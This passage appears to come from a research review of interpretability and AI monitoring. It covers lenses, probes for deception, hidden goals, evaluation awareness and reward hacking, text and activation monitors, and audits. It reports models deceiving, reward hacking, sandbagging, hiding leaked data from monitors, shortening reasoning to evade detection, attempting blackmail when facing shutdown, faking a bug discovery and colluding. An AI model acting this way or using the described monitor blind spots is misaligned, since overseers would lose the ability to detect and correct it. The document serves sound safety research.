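The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Both endpoints come from the same layer as the blend, so drift between layers can't distort the result.

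In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a blend that was 30% country A produced a state roughly 30% of the way along the line. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. The jump remained about as sharp in all later layers.

The change was less sudden than this description suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the *transition width*, the increase in α needed to take the share from 10% to 90%. If the share rose in proportion to α, the width would be 0.8. In Sonnet, the width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, so much of the sharpening happened before the workspace band begins.

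For the most ambiguous blends, the average share across sentences favoured neither country. This could mean that every state lay halfway between the two countries, or that about half the sentences had settled on each. In early layers, the individual shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares for the part of the state aligned with the lens's word directions were mostly near 0 or 1, but many of the shares for the rest of the state were still near 0.5. The shares for the rest of the state split into two groups later, within the workspace band.

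The Jacobian lens readings were consistent with this. They showed unblended countries some layers before 38% of the model's depth, but for the most ambiguous blends they showed neither country until about that depth.

These results are the best evidence that the lower boundary of the workspace band reflects something about the model and not only the lens. A measurement based on the weights alone also supports this. Attention layers are somewhat more closely matched to the outputs of individual MLP neurons at the start of the band, and this effect disappears shortly afterwards.

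The experiment is also evidence that some content has not yet formed in the early layers. At 15% of depth, a blended state did not yet represent one particular country, so a reader that didn't identify one would be correct.

The measurement doesn't show that the early layers are empty, because it works only if the states for pure A and pure B differ at every layer. It also doesn't show that anything special happens at one layer, since many small steps could add up to a sharp choice. Suppose each of five layers slightly exaggerates the lead of whichever country is ahead, by turning each country's share s into 3s² − 2s³. A share of 0.4 then becomes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. But if that were the explanation, the jump should keep getting sharper in later layers, and in Sonnet its sharpness levelled off.

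Blended embeddings are also unlike any input the model received in training, and choosing between two country names is simple. Curth and colleagues cite a study of natural ambiguity, such as whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river, in which the answer was readable about halfway through the network. A more complicated judgement, such as whether a user is lying, might be settled even later.

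### What a word means near the output

The same word in a readout can play different roles at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either that country or a different one, and removed the lens direction for the implied country at one of two depths. Their 63 test items covered countries and other kinds of concept.

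Removing the direction for "France" between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made the model less likely to say "France", whether it had to name France or avoid it. Removing the direction between 38% and 54% barely affected the model's ability to name France, but the model said "France" about five times as often when it had to avoid it. Removing the direction for another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The earlier representation seems to help the model keep track of what to avoid, while the later one pushes it to say the word. An overseer who finds "France" at 85% of depth has therefore mostly learned what the model is about to say.

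Late layers can also lose a correct answer. On family stories with ten steps, the logit lens found the right relationship in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time, but the model's final accuracy was 10%. Its top prediction was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because they gave the model plain text instead of the chat format it was trained on. Even so, an overseer who looked only at the last layer would underestimate what the model had worked out.

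### Counting letters

Datta and colleagues asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of the models did little better than that. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

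For each letter and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the count from the hidden state. They grouped the words by count, used up to five prompt templates for each, and kept the training and test words separate. In Qwen2.5-3B, they compared three positions:

| Position of the hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | Letter count in that token | Above 90% in the first layers |
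| Last token of the word | Letter count in the whole word | Reliably above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Letter count in the whole word | Consistently below 80% |

The count was readable from the early layers even when the model answered wrongly. So a simple reader can extract some information from these layers, even though lenses return noise at the same depth in other models. The count is also the kind of low-level content that the explanation under test predicts.

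Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it, but their evidence doesn't establish that the models compute it. Suppose the state for "apple" has one feature for a "p" in second place and another for a "p" in third place. A linear probe could add the two and output 2, even if the model never adds them. Each probe also counts only one letter, whereas the model has to work out from the prompt which letter to count. The probes show only that the state holds information about spelling from which the count can be worked out.

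To trace the suppression, they applied the logit lens to prompts that the models got wrong and followed the gap between two probabilities:

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, and the last layer's attention and MLP widened it by about 9 and 8 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP produced nearly all of the effect, at about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns.

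The gap between the two answers' probabilities has to widen somewhat, because the researchers selected prompts on which the model ends up preferring a wrong answer. If the lens gives both answers a probability near zero in the middle layers, the gap must open in later layers. It can also widen because the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct one loses none. Copying hidden states between prompts provided some independent support. In Qwen, the correct answer became less likely when the researchers replaced one late attention head's output with its output from a prompt that the model had handled better.

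Probe accuracy drops between the word and the end of the prompt, which suggests that the wrong answers may come from weak transfer of information as well as late suppression. The model has to carry the information to the position where it makes its prediction, and Datta and colleagues found no attention layer that did this strongly. Copying in the output of any one attention layer restored less than 5% of the correct behaviour.

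On either account, the layers nearest the output are the wrong place to look for what these models represent about a word. A lens applied there would mostly return Qwen's own answer, "1", and so would score well on agreement with the output. A probe on the word's own tokens, many layers earlier, would usually give the correct count.

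## Where safety-relevant signals appear and which layers monitors read

People who worry about hard-to-read layers often assume that a model does its safety-relevant work, such as deciding to deceive someone, in the middle of the network. Researchers can test part of this assumption by training a probe on each layer and seeing where a property is easiest to detect. In studies from 2026, safety-relevant signals are clear in the middle layers and often much closer to the output too. Several of the probes don't cover the first quarter of the network, so they can't show whether the signals start earlier.

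Most of these studies report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Deception

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. They don't have to prove that the model intended to deceive, but they still need to know what it believes. The falsehoods in their 163,016 training transcripts therefore contradict information in the context, as when the assistant claims that a test passed after a tool reported that it failed.

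They read six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of depth in nine open models, and compared four probe designs. The simplest fits a linear probe to each layer and averages only the probes whose training loss is below 0.6. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so this rule drops layers where the probe learned little. The most elaborate is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers. All four designs use the six layers together, so their scores show that this range contains the signal but not which layer has the strongest signal.

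The main tests used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of computer tasks in which an agent does ordinary work while following instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then took the probe's falsehood score for the answer "No" and subtracted its score for "Yes". If the subject of a transcript raises both scores by the same amount, the difference doesn't change.

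The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

This comparison somewhat favours the probes. The text monitors were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the probes read the hidden states of an agent that had been told about its side task. Counting the steps before the side task began as innocent limits this advantage, because the agent already had its instructions during those steps. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, which slightly inflates all the detection rates.

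*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports layer-by-layer results for a related property, whether an answer is false regardless of what the model believes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal on TruthfulQA was strongest near block 14 of 32, about 44% of the way through the model. Probes on three models scored between 0.904 and 0.925 at their best layers.

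On an easier test, HaluEval-QA, the probes scored at least 0.997, but a single measure of how widely attention spreads in the first block scored between 0.866 and 0.941. The model can hardly have checked any facts by then, so many of the answers can probably be classified by their length or wording. A near-perfect probe score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of where the model judges truth.

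### Goals instilled by training

Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Each version falsely denied its own goal and truthfully denied goals it didn't have. The probes distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the versions. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to underperform at mathematics.

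In one comparison, two versions of a model gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, and a probe still reached 0.995. A monitor that read only the answers could not have distinguished the true denial from the false one.

The middle layers were not the only place to find this information, however. The researchers also compared the model's own output probabilities:

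self-report = log p(admitting reply) − log p(denying reply)

Suppose a model almost always claims to have answered truthfully, but the probability that it admits to lying is 1% after an honest answer and 10% after a lie. Its self-report score is then −4.6 after the honest answer and −2.2 after the lie, although its most likely reply is the same both times. Across the eight versions, this score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most elaborate probe. The information was therefore about as easy to extract from the output as from the layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. On the agent tasks, however, the best probe detected more than the self-report at a 1% false-alarm rate.

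The eighth version shows that some trained-in behaviour may be undetectable on certain inputs, whichever layers a monitor reads. The researchers trained it to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe caught 94% of its lies to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the probe read that persona correctly, but an overseer who tested the model only as a free user would still miss the goal.

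These tests measure detection and don't show that the model uses the directions the probes found. Results in *The Model Organism Lottery* also suggest that trained-in traits are readable across a wide range of layers, since a language decoder worked well both near the middle of a 16-layer model and near its output.

### Awareness of being evaluated

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Across 35 models, the layer where a linear probe best distinguished test prompts from ordinary use was at a median of 46% of depth. This is the most direct support for the idea that a safety-relevant signal is clearest in the middle layers, although a median doesn't show how much individual models differ.

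Probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 even when rewritten prompts pushed the models' own judgements below chance. A model can therefore contain a clear signal that its answers don't reflect. Nayan and colleagues also added directions for evaluation awareness to the hidden states at several layers. This changed behaviour on three tasks, while adding random directions did not. This is good evidence that the signal affects behaviour, but because they changed several layers together, it doesn't show which layer has the most effect.

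It is less clear that the signal is awareness. Test questions often have a recognisable layout, such as a list of lettered answers, and Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary probes mostly tracked that layout. They found that the models' own judgements also seemed to rely on it. When they mixed test-like and casual layouts across both settings, the score for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. A probe that relied on layout would show the depth at which the model represents question format, rather than awareness.

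*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by using pairs of prompts that set the same task but frame it either as a test or as real use. In five of six models, probes on the last token of the prompt did best between the middle and the end of the network. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe worked in the first few layers and was near chance in all the others.

The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises an experiment on a much larger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. Anthropic weakened the model's directions for test awareness and related concepts. The model became more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Test awareness can therefore affect one safety-relevant behaviour while having little effect on others.

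### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a direction in the hidden states that accompanies this behaviour. The researchers found it by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of simple, artificial code examples from the average for another. They then searched ordinary web text for the passages that activate the direction most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well only on speed tests, and another was about an image model that hid information in its output.

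These passages suggest that the direction represents cheating in general rather than a quirk of the code examples. They also suggest that false alarms could occur, because a model might activate the same direction when it only reads about cheating, or considers it and decides against it. Still, Goodfire's probes detected some hacks that monitors of written reasoning missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data.

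*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained a separate probe at each of layers 9, 18, 22, 27 and 35 of a 36-layer model (25%, 50%, 61%, 75% and 97% of depth) and kept the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data. This is a sensible way to build a monitor, but it doesn't explain why that layer works.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of reward hacking at every token, separately for each chosen layer. It passes the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, compresses the resulting features and applies a linear classifier. The classifiers are trained to distinguish models fine-tuned to hack from control models. Fine-tuning may change a model's hidden states even when the model isn't hacking, so the classifiers could be detecting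 the fine-tuning as well as the hacking.

### Why the best layer for a probe can be misleading

The layer where a probe detects a property best may not be the layer that computes it. The residual stream carries information forward, and later layers can make that information easier to read by removing other content. Suppose that layer 10 adds a signal that raises a probe's score by 1 whenever the model is lying, and that unrelated content makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is 0.76. By layer 20, other layers have removed enough unrelated content to halve the standard deviation, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. A sweep across layers would then pick layer 20, although layer 10 added the signal.

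To find which layers carry out a computation, researchers have to intervene at one depth at a time. Gurnee and colleagues did this for two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that swapping the intermediate concept "spider" took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer "eight". The steering experiments by Nayan and colleagues show that evaluation awareness influences behaviour, but they don't show at which layers this happens.

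A layer's score also depends on which token the probe reads. Because the last-token probe failed in most of Nemotron3-49B's layers, the researchers tried averaging the probe's scores over all the tokens in the prompt. The layers where it failed might hold information about testing at other tokens, so an overseer who read only the last token could wrongly conclude that they hold none.

Which tokens a probe reads can matter even more during training, when the model's responses change. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes early probes that averaged the hidden states or read only the last token. These probes were very sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, so a short stretch of hacking in a long response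 can still raise the probe's score.

Sampling few layers further limits the conclusions. With probes only at 25% and 50% of depth, a signal that peaks at 38% will appear to peak at one or the other. And if the lowest probe is at 25% or 30%, we can't tell from even an excellent score there whether the signal was already present at 10%. Hollinsworth and colleagues released their training set, so anyone could run a better test by using it to train probes on every layer of an open model.

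On this evidence, the premise is only partly right. Evaluation awareness is often most readable around the middle layers, and probes that span the middle and later layers detect deception and hidden goals well. These results don't show that the computation is confined to the middle layers, and the self-report results show that some of the same information reaches the output.

### Monitors that read text

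Most of the monitoring that developers have described in detail uses text rather than hidden states. A text monitor is usually a language model that reads another model's outputs, its actions and sometimes its written reasoning (chain of thought). It has no access to any layer, so it can detect what happens in the middle of the network only if the model writes it down or acts on it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the inputs, chain of thought, actions and results whenever the model uses tools, both inside the company and in its products. OpenAI acknowledges a "significant compute cost".

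Developers can save computation by screening transcripts with a simple scan before a model reviews them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan looked for clues such as web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. This works when the behaviour leaves a recognisable trace in the text, but an unstated intention to deceive might not leave one.

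Written reasoning can make a large difference to what a text monitor catches. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a small text model to detect reward hacking from transcripts, then removed the agent's reasoning and other remarks, leaving only the task, the tool calls and the terminal output:

| Text available to the detector | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reasoning | 0.95 | 83% |
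| Reasoning removed only when testing | 0.62 | 9% |
| Reasoning removed in training and testing | 0.76 | 23% |

The detector in the last row had learned to work without reasoning, so its score is a fairer measure of how well hacks can be detected from actions alone. A monitor that relies on actions would miss about three-quarters of the hacks, though larger monitors may do better. The text monitors in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues did well without any reasoning, perhaps because sabotage is easier to spot in an agent's actions than cheating is.

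### How much reasoning goes unwritten

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company gave one monitor only the chain of thought, gave another only the actions, and let a third see everything, then checked their judgements against known answers. For most lengths of reasoning, the monitors that could see the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol.

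Most of the drop came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought. They were more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, much of the gap closed. It remained in two sets of tests where a change OpenAI had made to the task influenced Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

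The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In one task, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them with subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put them in conspicuously encoded comments. OpenAI concludes that Astra was no less inclined to hide the leak, but worse at it, which makes the monitor's better result less reassuring.

Astra could also complete a far wider range of tasks than earlier models could when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. Citing tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI adds that the length of task the model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. The company has no current plans to offer this mode to users. Any planning these tasks require must happen in the hidden states, which a text monitor can't read.

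In some tests, merely telling Astra about a monitor led it to shorten its chain of thought, which occasionally let it escape detection. When OpenAI told it to underperform, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide useful reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited to tasks it can do without much written reasoning. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and they don't show that it tries to do so in normal use.

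Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also acknowledges that the models don't always write down their awareness of being tested or their reasoning about how graders will score them. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the policy institute IST, describes a more worrying case in which an earlier model, during training, reasoned internally about how to disguise its actions from a grader but wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad.

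Anthropic used interpretability tools to score transcripts from its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness, on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a specific choice the model makes. According to Anthropic's results, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

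The 43% includes any cases in which the model also wrote that it suspected a test, so it doesn't measure the share of reasoning that goes unwritten. It also comes only from audits, where the model is right to suspect a test. cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the prevalence unclear, and that the company barely estimates how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Evidence from both companies shows that important reasoning can go unwritten, but neither has published a figure for how much does.

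### What activation monitors cost

An activation monitor adds little computation because it reads numbers that the model has already computed. For Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe on one layer needs 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of the roughly 8 billion that the model itself needs. A text monitor the same size as the model would roughly double the computation, because it would have to process the whole transcript again.

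The stronger probes need more compute than this. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask a question after every step, so the model processes a few extra tokens for each of the two possible answers. Their most elaborate design also runs a small transformer on the hidden states. They still describe the competing text monitors as needing orders of magnitude more compute.

Savings of this size matter because they make it practical to check every step, but a detector that checks everything also produces more false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

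r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

where r is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches, f is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and p is how common the bad cases are. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rate at which *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* set its threshold. If half of all runs contain a hack, 94% of the alarms are correct. If one run in a thousand does, only 1.6% are correct, and reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% raises this to about 7%.

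Reward hacking during training may be close to the first case. Goodfire found hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes copying a remembered solution when instructed to solve the problem. A probe with many false alarms could still be useful there, for instance to identify tasks that encourage cheating. Sabotage by a deployed agent is presumably much rarer, and each of the agent's many steps is another chance for a false alarm. If false alarms at different steps were independent, a 1% rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of innocent 100-step runs.

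Hollinsworth and colleagues encountered this problem on BashArena, where asking the model a general question produced false alarms on long episodes. They instead asked about a hidden side task, but such a specific question relies on knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect. They say that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use and call for more research on how best to use probes in monitoring. Even so, they strongly recommend using probes now in any deployment of potentially risky models. A probe that takes little compute could also serve as the first stage of a larger system, with a text monitor reviewing only what the probe flags.

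### Whether activation monitors skip the middle

Activation monitors read the middle layers. The six layers in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues lie at about 30%, 42%, 54%, 66%, 78% and 90% of depth, and all but the lowest would fall inside the workspace band if the models matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the reward-hacking study with five probes, three of the probes read layers between 50% and 75% of depth. Hollinsworth and colleagues also describe Constitutional Classifiers++, a production-grade defence against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training). It joins the hidden states of several layers into one long vector and scores this vector with a linear classifier as the text streams.

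These monitors tend to skip roughly the first quarter of the layers. They may miss little if judgements about honesty or testing develop in later layers. The Nemotron3-49B result is a reason to check, though, because a developer who had placed a last-token probe only in that model's middle layers would have found almost nothing.

These monitors also don't need to put a layer's content into words, so a probe could still work below 58% of depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the logit lens fails. But each probe covers only one kind of behaviour, so a monitor for falsehoods could miss a harmful plan that the model carries out without producing any statement it represents as false.

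The larger gap is that some of the most extensive monitoring in use reads no layers. OpenAI checks every tool-using run of GPT-6 Astra with a text monitor and lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating. If models continue to write down less of their reasoning, a text monitor will miss more of the computation throughout the network, including in layers that existing probes can read.

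## What audits have read from the middle layers and what they can miss

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find, but lenses and language decoders need no target, so an auditor can run them on a transcript without first deciding what to look for. In 2026, several groups tested whether these open-ended readouts of the middle and later layers reveal things nobody had specified. The readouts produced some valuable leads, but they also raised false alarms and failed one test that looked easy.

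### A blackmail scenario

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model plays an email assistant at a company. From the emails, it learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state disposes the model to say, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it reads these emails. At the emails about the affair, the words included "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, they included "threat" and "survival". Just before the model began its response, they included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

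An auditor would want to know about these words, but they don't show intent. Sonnet 4.5 attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt. The hidden states before the response are the same in every run of a given prompt, so an alarm triggered by "threatening" would have gone off every time. An auditor can't tell from a list of words whether the model is planning to threaten someone, has noticed that the scenario invites it, or is about to refuse.

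The lens also returned "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected its behaviour by removing the lens directions for 28 related words and word fragments, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", from the workspace band at every token. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of the 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

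In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda calls this experiment confounded. Removing the direction for a word may simply stop the model from writing it, and a model that has written "this is a test" is more likely to act as if it is being tested. Nanda still expects a real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, the chance of no attempts in 52 independent runs would be about 2%.

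### Leads that nobody had asked for

In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. When applied to the text of the false results, the lens produced "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model treated them as a prompt injection, text planted to hijack its behaviour. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript, and considers the case strong evidence that the lens is useful for generating hypotheses.

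The lens also returned revealing words in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens returned "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the verb "add", both before the model had written anything about deception.

Natural language autoencoders, which describe a hidden state in free text, helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the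 original language. These examples are better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the researchers could check them without the autoencoder.

The token at which a reading is taken can matter as much as the reading's content. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how internal features influence the output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

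These are individual cases, so they don't show how often readouts mislead. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens's top words sometimes make no sense, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

### Models trained to misbehave

Models with a known hidden trait allow a fairer test. One such model learned about ways to cheat at programming tasks from synthetic documents, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally went through safety training. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens after each stage, and to a baseline model trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten at the start of responses to 40 ordinary coding prompts.

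When they read the state at a forced first word, "I", these words were almost absent in the baseline and common at all three later stages. On a request for a credit-card number checker, the words read from the baseline included "code" and "request", while those from the later stages included "fake" and "fraud". Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and safety training partly weakened it.

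The signal was already substantial after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating. Since the documents describe cheating, the lens may have picked up their vocabulary rather than an intention to cheat. The increase during reinforcement learning suggests the signal is also related to the behaviour. Nanda is not particularly impressed, because the direction for this kind of misalignment is probably easy to find.

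The other model had a hidden objective involving reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. It was first trained on text about a fictional paper listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. At the start of the model's responses, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a baseline model on any prompt, and the logit lens returned neither for the misaligned model. Nanda finds this more impressive, but cautions that such training may make a model represent its narrow subject constantly. A hidden objective that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

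Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an automated audit around a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, which was that it knew its habits exploited the biases of reward models. The agent could always talk to the model, and the researchers varied the agent's other tools, which included the autoencoder, an SAE and a search of the training data. Another model graded the final reports using a rubric the researchers had adjusted to match their own judgements of 22 reports.

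| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause |
| Pretraining data, including the documents about the paper | No benefit, because search alone worked well |
| All training data | The agent found the root cause more often |

The SAE did not reliably help in any of these settings. The agent did better with only the pretraining data than with all the training data. When it had all the data, it tended to assume the fault came from later training, so it searched that data and missed the documents.

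The result without training data matters most, because an outside auditor may not have access to any. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights held some knowledge of the fictional paper. An explanation that mentions reward-model bias could therefore come partly from the decoder's weights rather than entirely from the hidden state. Such explanations can still reveal a hidden objective, but they are weaker evidence of what the model was representing at a particular token. The autoencoder also didn't help the agent find many more of the individual habits.

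### Unspoken recognition of tests

A model may still recognise tests even when it mentions them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them spontaneously 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

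Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for this silent recognition in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation for any of those tokens indicated a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

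Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the flagged share, and strengthening the model's own direction for test awareness raised it. The flagged share therefore seems to track test awareness, but it isn't the share of responses in which the model was aware of a test. With 50 explanations per response, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand explanations would by itself flag about 5% of responses. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model openly said that it suspected a test in more responses than the method flagged. Even explanations of tokens next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion.

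Gurnee and colleagues compared this method with a simple Jacobian lens score, which measures how strongly the lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated nouns. The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts of Opus 4.6. The lens score distinguished these from a sample of unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement gives some support to both methods, but neither provides a true label.

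Donnelly and colleagues built a model that does provide a label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about fictional models that write "§" whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep the symbol and any mention of testing out of its reasoning, while still writing the symbol in its answer. The resulting model often marks a prompt as a test without mentioning testing.

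When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional models, it wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%. It rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that this was an evaluation. On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, the rate was 14.8%.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states at 11 points before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 Jacobian lens scores, and activation oracles, which answer questions about a hidden state. The lens scores covered the layers that correspond to the workspace band. None predicted the symbol reliably, even though the model relied on obvious cues.

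This doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information. Donnelly and colleagues built every reader on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the symbol meant, and the later training may have changed how the model represents tests. The symbol may also stand for something narrower than awareness. The model nearly always wrote it for exam questions but seldom for harmful requests, which were tests too. If the symbol marks prompts that look like exams, words such as "fictional" would be a poor guide to it.

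The result still weakens the case for using these methods as detectors. Earlier probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but that task was easier because it only required identifying the kind of prompt. Here, the task was to predict which prompts the model itself would treat as tests.

### Collusion between agents

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, applied the Jacobian lens to groups of four DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents. In some runs, two agents had private instructions to work together against the group's task. Readouts taken just before the agents replied contained words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 of 100 colluding agents, compared with 33 when the same agents received honest instructions.

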